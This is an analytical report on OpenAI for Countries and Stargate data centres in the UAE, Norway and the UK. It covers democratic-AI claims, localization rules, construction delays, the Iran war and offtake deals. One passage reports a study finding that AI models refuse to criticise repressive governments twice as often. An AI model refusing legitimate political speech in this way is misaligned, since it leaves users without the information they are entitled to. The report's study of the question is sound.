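# OpenAI for Countries and the Stargate data centres outside the United States

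## What OpenAI offered governments and what it meant by "democratic AI"

OpenAI for Countries is a programme through which the American company OpenAI offers governments data centres on their own territory, versions of its chatbot ChatGPT adapted to local needs, and joint investment. The company launched it on 7 May 2025 as a branch of Stargate, its data centre programme, and presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI". The first partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of hereditary monarchies. Projects in Norway, the United Kingdom and other countries followed.

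Stargate began as a project within the United States. OpenAI announced it at the White House in January 2025 with President Trump and two partners, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software and cloud company Oracle. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a policy paper from that June, describes a plan to invest $500 billion in new US infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with a campus on nearly 1,000 acres in Abilene, Texas. The money would buy compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

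Other governments wanted AI data centres within their own borders. A hospital or tax office that sends its records to a data centre abroad exposes them to another country's laws, and a foreign supplier can cut off the service. According to Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty myth making in the AI race*, demand for "sovereign AI" (AI that a country can run under its own laws, usually on machines at home) dates only from the US trade war with China in 2018, and grew with fears about the supply of chips from Taiwan. US export policy gave some countries another reason. Biden-era rules would have capped the number of advanced US chips that India, Singapore and Malaysia could buy, as Chatham House noted in *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025), though the Trump administration was reportedly planning to loosen them.

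Few of these countries could build a rival to ChatGPT. *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) described the cost as prohibitive for most nations. So there was a market for something between importing an American service and developing a national one. Governments had asked OpenAI for this, often at the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025.

### The terms of the offer

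The launch announcement, *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (OpenAI, 2025), describes the offer in general terms, without prices, ownership shares or dates. The evidence on who pays and who controls what therefore comes partly from its wording and partly from what OpenAI executives told reporters that month.

OpenAI mainly offered to help build data centres inside the partner country. Partner countries would help fund them, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), and OpenAI left the details to each deal. In the first deal, in Abu Dhabi, the local AI company G42 agreed to pay for the buildings while OpenAI and Oracle operate the site, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. The host gets data under its own jurisdiction and, OpenAI hopes, new local industries, while OpenAI gets capacity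 in buildings someone else paid for and entry to a new market. Axios judged that expansion abroad would be one key to making the company's enormous investments pay off.

OpenAI also offered a version of ChatGPT for citizens, customized for the local language and culture and meant mainly for health care, education and public services. It did not say who would pay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an audience in Malaysia, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." This somewhat overstates the customer's control. In a paper of 17 May 2025 on the programme's security, OpenAI reserved the right to approve every person and organisation with access to its models. A partner government can shape the models only through settings and training that OpenAI agrees to.

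Speaking on the same stage, Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, took a more modest view of sovereignty. According to Schwartz, Evtimov suggested that countries could rely on open-source models for particular jobs where other costs grew too high, and said this was "probably as sovereign as it will get".

OpenAI was responsible for security at its own expense, and it promised to keep investing in safeguards for the models and the buildings that house them. It would evaluate the risks of each new model before deploying it, and it warned that some advanced models might be incompatible with certain environments. A government that has helped to pay for a data centre therefore has no assurance that the newest model will run there.

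A national start-up fund would combine local money with OpenAI's. In its announcement, OpenAI did not specify what share each side would contribute or who would choose the companies. The fund would give local founders capital, and OpenAI would presumably gain firms that build on its models.

The most unusual term was that partner countries would invest in expanding "the global Stargate Project". Ten days later, in the security paper, OpenAI described these investments as commitments to expand Stargate "here in the U.S." Under that description, a partner would pay for infrastructure both at home and in the United States. It might earn a return on the American part, but OpenAI did not say what kind of stake the partner would receive.

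Under these terms, the US government contributes no money but has a great deal of control. Advanced AI chips cannot be shipped to a given country or buyer without an export licence from the US Commerce Department, so the US government can withhold the hardware for any agreement between OpenAI and a foreign government. OpenAI also said it would work closely with Washington to decide where its technology could go.

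OpenAI's goal for the first phase was "pursuing" ten projects with countries or regions. With that wording, it committed only to attempting ten projects, not to delivering ten working data centres.

OpenAI stated its priorities most plainly in the security paper, which gives the programme three aims: to extend and maintain "our technology leadership", to build a broad international coalition for US-built democratic AI, and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A partner can have a large data centre, but if OpenAI achieves these aims, no partner will have the most advanced one. That may be a good deal for a small country with no ambition to lead in AI, but the sovereignty it offers is limited. OpenAI supplemented the terms with a statement of principles on 12 September 2025 and with rules on localization, meaning the adaptation of a shared model to a country's language,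 laws and norms, on 6 February 2026.

### Two meanings of "democratic AI"

OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI whose development, use and deployment protect and incorporate long-standing democratic principles. It gave three examples: people can decide for themselves how to use and direct AI, governments are prevented from using it "to amass control", and companies compete freely in an open market. The idea goes back to an op-ed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote for the Washington Post in 2024. The examples don't include elections, independent courts or a free press. The definition seems to set a standard of conduct and doesn't require a partner country to be a democracy, so a monarchy could meet it in principle.

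OpenAI has used "democratic AI" in a second sense. In *Ideas to Power Democratic AI*, written for a European audience, the company contrasted democratic AI with an "autocratic version" from China and said it wanted AI around the world to rest on American rather than Chinese technology. In this sense, AI is democratic because of who built it. A sale to the UAE counts as a gain for democracy because the product is not Chinese, however the UAE uses it. I think a good part of the dispute over the label comes from switching between the two senses, since a deal in the Gulf can easily meet the second but not the first.

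Take the first sense, then, and try it on the UAE.

The UAE does moderately well on the freedom to direct AI. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI would keep offering the global version of ChatGPT there, with limits where Emirati law prohibits certain content. Residents can use much the same tool as people elsewhere, but they have no vote on the laws that restrict it.

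The example about amassing control is harder to apply to the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42, OpenAI's main partner in the country. He is also the president's brother, the government's national security adviser and the head of its biggest sovereign wealth fund. These ties are not evidence of misuse, but they mean that the government would have to prevent itself from amassing control through AI.

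The uses Abu Dhabi has announced so far are fairly routine. On 2 November 2026 the emirate and OpenAI launched a project that turns regulations into a form AI systems can read, so that they can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reported that a pilot was already running on food imports, that officials could trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and that officials kept the final decision. These details come from the government's own statement. The Department of Government Enablement, which is part of the same government, both leads and governs the project. In a parliamentary democracy one would expect an outside auditor or a committee of elected members to have some say.

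In its 2026 *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI wrote that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "regimes unaccountable to their populations". But it acknowledged that some important US allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those allies, strategic alignment may be relevant but not decisive, and OpenAI will also weigh human rights, oversight and the risks of the proposed use. It rules out mass domestic surveillance for every partner. These principles apply to national security and law enforcement, so they probably don't cover a tool for checking food imports.

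The evidence on free competition is mixed. OpenAI has no monopoly in Abu Dhabi. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot as the standard AI productivity tool for the emirate's government, and the UAE also develops its own models. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the UAE unveiled Jais 3, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, had built to handle Arabic dialects. But nine days after that report, Inception42 signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government offices, businesses and schools. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, had bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. The same group of companies is therefore OpenAI's partner, its competitor in Arabic and, through MGX, one of its owners. Foreign suppliers can compete for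 this market, but they have to win over a few closely connected buyers.

CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives several reasons why the UAE and Saudi Arabia became early partners for American AI: geopolitical urgency, state money to invest, commercial appeal to US firms, and centralized governance. Centralized governance gets a data centre approved quickly, but it is also what OpenAI warns about in its second example.

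### The ChatGPT version for the UAE government

The sharpest test of OpenAI's definition of "democratic AI" is a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. On 6 February 2026 Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working with G42 to tune it to the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor that it was designed for the government's own use. Albergotti expected it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and said it might come with limits on content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

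That last claim comes from a single unnamed person. It describes what the customer hoped for while the parties were still working out details, so it does not show that OpenAI agreed.

The technique used to adapt a model to a local dialect could also adapt it to a government's political line. Developers make a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the money, the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developers show it examples of the answers they want, or score the answers it gives, and adjust it to make the preferred kind more likely. To make a local version, OpenAI adds more post-training but doesn't repeat pre-training, which would cost too much. A small adjustment can be enough for a dialect because the pre-training data already contains Arabic. The same process works with sample answers in Emirati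 Arabic and with sample answers that flatter the ruling family.

The restrictions are never fully reliable. Albergotti points out that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can "jailbreak" them by finding prompts that get around the restrictions.

OpenAI published its localization rules on the day of the Semafor report. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localization may affect language or tone but cannot change the substance or balance of the facts. When a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the response will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. ChatGPT will also flag added information. On first reading, these rules seem to prevent ChatGPT from adopting a monarchy's political line.

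They do not all apply to every version, however. OpenAI divides them into "red-line principles" for all deployments, explicitly including OpenAI for Countries, and further commitments for what it calls first-party experiences, the products that it provides directly to consumers. The dividing line is clearer in the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) "encourages" outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the further commitments, and adds that it does not require them to. If a chatbot for Emirati officials counts as an organisation's deployment, which seems the natural reading, the rules fall out like this:

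| Rule | ChatGPT for consumers | Version for a government's own use |
|---|---|---|
| No help with persecution or mass surveillance | Binding | Binding |
| No manipulation, large-scale exclusion or erosion of civic participation | Binding | Binding |
| Privacy of people's interactions with AI | Binding | Binding |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Binding | Encouraged |
| No change to the substance or balance of facts | Binding | Encouraged |
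| Notice of omitted or added content | Binding | Encouraged |

The promises that would rule out a political line are in the lower half. That leaves the government version with the ban on manipulation and on eroding civic participation. A chatbot with a royalist slant arguably breaks that ban, but one could also argue that a civil servant who uses it to draft a memo is not being manipulated, since the slant is the employer's known position. OpenAI has not said how it would decide such a case.

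Even for consumers, the rule on notice is suited to omissions rather than slant. If the law forbids a topic, the software can detect the topic and show a message. A slant that comes from post-training changes the emphasis throughout, so there is no specific omission to trigger a message. Only the rule on the balance of facts covers that case, and that rule is optional for organisations.

OpenAI's original offer to governments, in May 2025, was for customized ChatGPT for their citizens. Which of OpenAI's rules apply may depend on who distributes it. If OpenAI serves the product to the public itself, all the rules apply. If a ministry or a company like G42 distributes it under its own contract, perhaps only the rules in the upper half of the table do. The same uncertainty applies in Estonia, where OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the national curriculum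 and local teaching methods. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to educational institutions. Although Estonia isn't suspected of wanting propaganda in its schools, students' protection against it may come more from Estonian institutions than from OpenAI's rules.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released the UAE version. The four agreements of 2 November cover the permit project, investment analysis at the sovereign investor Mubadala, the state oil company ADNOC and the five-year arrangement with Inception42. The state news agency's account, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), describes OpenAI's GPT models running on chips inside the UAE but does not mention a specially tuned ChatGPT. A senior Abu Dhabi official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing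 times*, that the partnership had begun early in the year, around the time Semafor published its story. The tuned version may have developed into this work, or it may exist as an unannounced internal tool.

### The argument for engagement

OpenAI's executives have defended the programme mainly by contrasting it with autocratic AI. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said at the launch that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. Two weeks later, when OpenAI announced the Abu Dhabi project, he spoke of leading as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails" and added that only two countries could build at this scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). Kwon put more emphasis on the partner countries, saying in Malaysia that the programme would help them determine their own future in AI and that OpenAI's job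 was to listen to what they wanted, including localized models.

Together these remarks make a case for engagement, on the grounds that the UAE will get powerful AI whether or not OpenAI supplies it. OpenAI's AI would come with a ban on persecution and mass surveillance, and OpenAI could withdraw it. If OpenAI refuses, a Chinese company may supply the same thing without those conditions, in which case the refusal would protect nobody.

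One can accept most of this and still object to the word "democratic". An American chatbot may well be better for Emiratis than a Chinese one, but being the lesser evil doesn't make it democratic. Calling the deal democratic also lends a monarchy some respectability that it has not earned by changing how it governs. And if the state is allowed a version exempt from the rule on balanced facts, American technology will spread the monarchy's message about as well as Chinese technology would.

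The engagement argument depends on two premises. One of them, that there are only two suppliers, is roughly right at the top of the market. The UAE has tried for years to develop its own Arabic models, but frontier systems remain out of its reach. Below the frontier, governments have more choice because they can run open-source models themselves, as Evtimov suggested. A refusal by OpenAI would therefore not leave the UAE with China as its only option.

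I am more doubtful about the other premise, that a supplier has influence over its customer. OpenAI says it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership that goes persistently wrong, but it also needs the Gulf's money. When Semafor reported on the tuned ChatGPT, Altman was seeking a further $50 billion, and Albergotti thought that Abu Dhabi might be crucial to getting it. OpenAI signed the November 2026 agreements while pursuing another huge funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). OpenAI can still refuse a request from Abu Dhabi, but refusing could lose it investment.

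Some evidence suggests that models defer to repressive governments even when they haven't been tuned for them. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review decisions about online speech, published a study that found leading AI models twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments (Constantin, 2026, *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*). Both sides can use this finding. If ordinary models already avoid such criticism, withholding tuned versions from monarchies will not solve the problem. But a government that wants a compliant chatbot would also be starting with a model that is already reluctant to criticise it.

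Better evidence would have to come from the UAE version. Outside researchers could ask it and the global ChatGPT the same few hundred political questions, in Arabic and in English, and compare the facts and notices each one gives. If the answers differed only in dialect and in openly marked omissions, that would support OpenAI's account of localization, even where its rules are optional. An unmarked royalist slant, or the withdrawal of the global version from Emirati users, would support the critics. Supporting the engagement argument would also require a case in which OpenAI turned down a partner government's request, or attached a condition that the government then kept. OpenAI says its decisions on national security work will build up into a kind of case law, but it has promised to share those precedents only inside the company.

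## Stargate UAE: who builds it, who uses it and what has been built

Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, was the first Stargate project outside the United States. It is a 1 gigawatt (GW) cluster inside the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned 5 GW of data centres. News reports often treat the two as one project. President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. OpenAI, G42 and four other companies announced Stargate UAE on 22 May and expected its first 200 megawatts (MW), 4% of the campus's planned capacity, to go live in 2026.

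OpenAI is only one of the campus's intended customers. The compute there is for US hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google) and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that in October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining. A G42 executive told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *From Oil to AI*, that G42 was discussing the remaining 4 GW with other American hyperscalers.

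The phrase "first phase" is also ambiguous. The Commerce Department and the news agency Reuters use it for the whole 1 GW cluster, while the head of Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign investor, has used it for the first 200 MW. A report that the first phase is on schedule can refer to either.

The two governments promoted the location by pointing out that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip takes roughly 32 milliseconds to a data centre 3,200 km away and about 120 milliseconds to one 12,000 km away. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the difference.

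Electricity is a better reason to build in Abu Dhabi. However, at full capacity the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The plan is to supply it from nuclear, solar and gas plants.

### The companies and who controls them

According to SoftBank's announcement, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 builds Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and security. SoftBank is a partner, but the announcement lists no specific task for it. Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is the site's developer.

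G42 is paying for the buildings and may also own the chips inside them. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, lists G42 as the chips' likely owner and OpenAI as their user. If that is right, OpenAI is essentially a tenant, and most of the capital comes from Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI puts the cost of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion, and Reuters put it at $30 billion. The launch announcements did not disclose the rent, the length of any lease or how much of the gigawatt OpenAI has agreed to take. Those terms would determine who loses money if demand falls short.

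Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, which Mubadala also backs. He chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, where the crown prince is vice-chairman and Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is a member. So the people who oversee AI policy in the emirate also build the data centre, finance the builder and buy OpenAI's services. This probably speeds up approvals, but it also means that any serious dispute between OpenAI and its landlord would be a dispute with the government.

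### The Emirati investment in the United States

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the deal as "dual investments", with a cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati money for Stargate sites in the United States. The consortium said, less specifically, that it expected "UAE entities" to invest more in American digital infrastructure projects such as Stargate. Neither announcement gave an amount, an investor or a date.

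Neither text promised equal amounts, although people sometimes call this a matching investment. If the Emiratis did match the cost of Stargate UAE, they would have to invest at least $30 billion in American sites. The UAE's plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States does not establish the amount. The UAE announced that plan before the Stargate deal, and it covers energy, advanced technology and other sectors as well as AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi and US President participate* (2025).

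Emirati investors who buy OpenAI shares own part of the company, not part of a data centre in Texas. In November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a further OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to invest in the US sites and cut its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia chips and other American technology. The size of the investment is less clear.

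### Free ChatGPT Plus for every resident

Reports in May 2025 suggested that everyone in the UAE would get ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, for free. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog said OpenAI had promised an "enhanced version" at no charge nationwide. OpenAI's own announcement described the UAE as the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" but did not mention a price or a subscription.

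There is no sign that residents received the subscription. The service OpenAI launched in the country in August 2026 is for organisations, and the company's four agreements of November 2026 are with state bodies and companies. The most likely explanation is that reporters mistook a vague sentence for a firm offer, although OpenAI may have considered a free plan and dropped it.

### Construction up to December 2026

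Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025. In October, G42 said construction was well under way and that it expected to reach the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). A satellite image from 16 November shows both buildings partly built, and Epoch AI found no clear evidence in the image of work on any other buildings.

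On 5 December 2025, Al Mubarak told a conference in Abu Dhabi that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were working on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, according to Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*.

The builders missed that date. By June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the opening was expected before the end of the year. In early September Khazna said it was still planning on the fourth quarter. G42 had promised only "2026", and in late October it still had not named a day, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The project is not yet late by G42's original promise, but it has less than four weeks left.

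As of 5 December 2026, the first 200 MW do not appear to be running. Epoch AI updated its entry on 18 November and still listed the site as under construction, with no capacity in operation. However, the newest satellite image in the entry was a year old, which weakens this evidence. Epoch AI's forecast of a December opening is based on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. The Ajman building is more than a year behind schedule and is now also due in December. In November 2025, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman building but were going up faster.

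In August 2026, however, the technology site tbreak reported in *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* that Stargate UAE was starting to come online in phases. It was repeating another outlet, and a few weeks later Khazna described the first 200 MW as still to come. A small part of the site could already be in use, but G42 and OpenAI have publicized every earlier step and would very likely have announced the opening of the first Stargate abroad.

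Epoch AI expects the 200 MW, once running, to provide the compute of about 253,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip it uses as a unit for comparing data centres. It expects about 2 million H100-equivalents from the full gigawatt. That is eight times the compute for five times the power, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips. Export rules should delay the supply of chips less than they once did. In 2026 the Trump administration eased them to let certain companies, including G42, buy advanced AI chips without US approval for each purchase, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an Arabic version of a Bloomberg story in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية).

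Epoch AI's central estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. This seems optimistic, because Epoch AI has to assume that work on eight more buildings began soon after its last image, and G42's forecast of three years, made in October 2025, would mean late 2028. Neither forecast seems to account for the war.

### The war with Iran

When war began in February 2026, Iran responded to US and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

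Al-Eqtisadiah reported on 5 September that in July satellite images had shown damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain, after Iran announced that it had aimed missiles at them. The newspaper also reported a new exchange of strikes between Iran and the United States.

Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE by name. In April its armed forces released a video that presented the complex as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts US troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. Reuters did not report any strike on the construction site.

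On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising the plan for the 5 GW campus. Its six anonymous sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four said the single 10-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three of the six said the new design included electronic jamming and interceptors against drones and missiles.

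Two of Reuters' sources said the first phase is expected to go ahead at the original site, with some added protection against air attack. Reuters uses "first phase" for the 1 GW cluster, so this presumably covers all of Stargate UAE, not just the two buildings already under way. The remaining 4 GW would be spread out.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" in line with security and resilience standards. That statement is consistent with almost everything the six people described. OpenAI said it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" but did not address the redesign. It had given Bloomberg nearly the same answer a week earlier. Reuters could not establish how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and dates.

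Spreading the campus across several sites would hinder training more than inference. Training a large model uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so it helps to have them on one site. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, is easy to split up because a small group of chips can handle each request. The consortium had advertised Stargate UAE mainly for inference, which a dispersed campus could still do, but every location would need its own power lines, cooling and guards. Putting halls underground protects the chips, but nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and at least some of the cooling equipment has to stay on the surface.

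The harder problem may be finding tenants for the other 4 GW. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can build and power data centres, but that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers the projects could end up as high-tech property with no servers. Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence, but as a developer with buildings to fill it has an interest in saying so, and a list of signed tenants would be stronger evidence.

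The name may not last as long as the buildings. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, the campus has reportedly stopped calling its first phase "Stargate".

### What OpenAI already runs in the UAE

OpenAI began processing data in the UAE before the cluster opened. Since November 2025 organisations in the UAE have been able to store their ChatGPT data there, an option called data residency. In August 2026 OpenAI added inference residency, under which chips inside the UAE also run the model on that data. Inference residency was previously available only in the United States and Europe, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. It is open to eligible businesses, public bodies and educational institutions, and to developers who build on OpenAI's models.

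The guarantee covers less than its name suggests. Logging in, routing and analytics can still take place abroad, and anything a user sends to an outside app or search provider falls under that provider's rules. At launch, GPT-5.2 was the only model available locally, and image generation was missing. tbreak pointed out that customers who wanted the newer GPT-5.6 family had to let their requests leave the country. A ministry in Abu Dhabi that insists on local processing has therefore already had to use an older model. OpenAI had raised this possibility in its original offer.

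OpenAI has not named the data centre that does this work. The Abu Dhabi government's account of the November agreements, published in Gulf News, refers only to "GPUs within UAE data centres" (GPUs are the chips that run AI models). The service was running in August, but in September Khazna still expected to switch on the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE in the fourth quarter. OpenAI is therefore almost certainly using other data centres in the country, unless part of the new site opened early without an announcement. It may move the work to Stargate UAE later.

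The agreements signed on 2 November 2026 depend on this local service. The permit-checking project uses it, and so will the state oil company ADNOC, which plans to use OpenAI's models for operational, commercial and investment decisions. Mubadala will use the models to look for investments and assess their risks. G42's subsidiary Inception42 is a party to the ADNOC and Mubadala deals and to the five-year agreement to sell OpenAI's technology to large Emirati organisations.

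The government called ADNOC the first energy company to deploy OpenAI's "frontier technology". OpenAI may have added newer models to the local service since August, but if the service still offered only GPT-5.2 in November, that description was somewhat overstated.

None of these projects needs a gigawatt. Checking food import permits and drafting investment analyses would use a tiny share of even the first 200 MW, and OpenAI was able to start on them without Stargate UAE. OpenAI will need customers well beyond the Emirati state to fill the cluster, either in the region or among its users elsewhere. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has said the infrastructure could reach about four billion people, but EconoTimes found no overseas customer named in the company's announcement.

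## Norway, the United Kingdom and other countries: from announcement to contract

Stargate UAE is behind its builders' schedule, but G42 is paying for it and the first two buildings are well advanced. OpenAI's projects in Norway and the United Kingdom stalled before OpenAI had signed a contract to rent anything.

A data centre of this kind normally takes five steps to get from an announcement to a working site:

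1. A memorandum of understanding: the parties sign a statement of intent, which usually doesn't oblige anyone to build or pay.
2. A named offtaker: the developer says which customer it expects to rent the capacity.
3. A signed offtake contract: the customer promises to pay for a set amount of capacity, usually for several years.
4. Power and financing: the grid operator agrees to supply the site, and banks or investors put up the money.
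5. Installed chips: the developer fits out the halls and the customer starts using them.

The order can vary, and some developers secure power first. But banks are reluctant to lend much without a customer contract, because the customer's payments will repay the loan. An announcement that names a famous customer but has no contract can look very similar to one that has a contract.

### Stargate Norway

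Nscale, a London company that builds data centres and rents out the chips inside them, launched Stargate Norway on 31 July 2025 with OpenAI and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company. Nscale (2025) described a 230 MW site at Kvandal, outside the Arctic town of Narvik, which it hoped to expand by 290 MW, and set a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. The region has plenty of hydropower, few local users and limited transmission lines to carry the surplus elsewhere, so electricity costs much less there than in most of Europe.

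Nscale would design and build the site, and a joint venture split equally between Nscale and Aker would own it. OpenAI was only a prospective customer. *Introducing Stargate Norway* said that OpenAI "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", with an option to take more later.

Reports differ on whether the two owners committed $1 billion to the first 20 MW between them or $1 billion each. Their joint release supports the lower total. It gives a commitment of about $1 billion, including at least $250 million of equity "on a 100% basis", which means that the figure covers the whole venture. The owners would contribute equally, so each would put in at least $125 million of equity, and most of the remaining $750 million would presumably be debt. Nscale's lawyers, Winston & Strawn, also described a $1 billion project in *Nscale Forms $1 Billion AI Data Center Joint Venture with Aker*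 (2025). The lower total is also closer to Epoch AI's estimate of $38 million per MW for Stargate UAE, since it works out to $50 million per MW, compared with $100 million for a $2 billion total.

Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, soon became the site's paying customer. When the joint venture deal closed in October 2025, Aker (2025) described a five-year, multi-billion-dollar offtake agreement with Microsoft as the venture's anchor and mentioned OpenAI's part only as a "project". Nscale (2025) put Microsoft's order at about 52,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. In March 2026, Aker (2026) announced that it would end the equal partnership by exchanging its half of the venture for more shares in Nscale. The exchange would make Aker the largest shareholder in Nscale and Nscale the sole owner of the site.

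On 14 April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs at Narvik in 2027. This added to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI had discussed renting capacity at the site but never reached an agreement with Nscale.

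OpenAI reportedly planned to rent compute in Norway through Microsoft instead. Microsoft would have the long-term commitment to Nscale, and OpenAI would be Microsoft's customer. That may be why *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still called OpenAI a customer of the Narvik site in September, though the description could also be left over from the 2025 announcement.

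On 11 May, after the Microsoft contract was expanded, five lenders, including Norway's state export credit agency, committed a further $790 million to Narvik, according to Nscale (2026). The deal also includes an uncommitted option for another $790 million to fund a further 115 MW. Since the two amounts are equal, the committed loan probably also supports about 115 MW, half of the original 230 MW plan.

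Fenstad reported that the contractor Hent had started work on three buildings totalling 100 MW and planned to finish them in 2027. Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, also gave 2027 for the first data centre at Narvik. Nscale will therefore miss the target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. It may also need more buildings for Microsoft. The original plan allowed 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, and at that rate 100 MW would power about 43,000 GPUs, roughly half the number in Microsoft's two orders. This estimate is rough because newer chips draw different amounts of power and Hent may not be the only builder.

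Norway will probably get a large AI data centre, but not the one advertised under OpenAI for Countries. In 2025 Nscale and Aker promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access. Nscale's announcement of the expanded Microsoft deal doesn't mention this. The promise may still stand, but Microsoft now has priority for most of the capacity.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in July 2025 to explore the country's infrastructure needs and speed up its use of AI. Stargate UK followed in September, during President Trump's state visit, with Nscale and Nvidia as partners. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UK* that it "will explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. OpenAI had committed only to considering the 8,000, and even 31,000 was less than a third of the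 number planned for Norway.

The partners mentioned several sites but named only Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, north-east England. Computer Weekly put the existing data centre capacity there at about 35 MW and found no planning applications or construction for more. If the chips each used as much power as those in the Norwegian plan, 8,000 would need about 18 MW and 31,000 about 71 MW. The smaller order might have fitted into the existing halls, if they had space, but the larger one would have needed new buildings at Cobalt Park or elsewhere.

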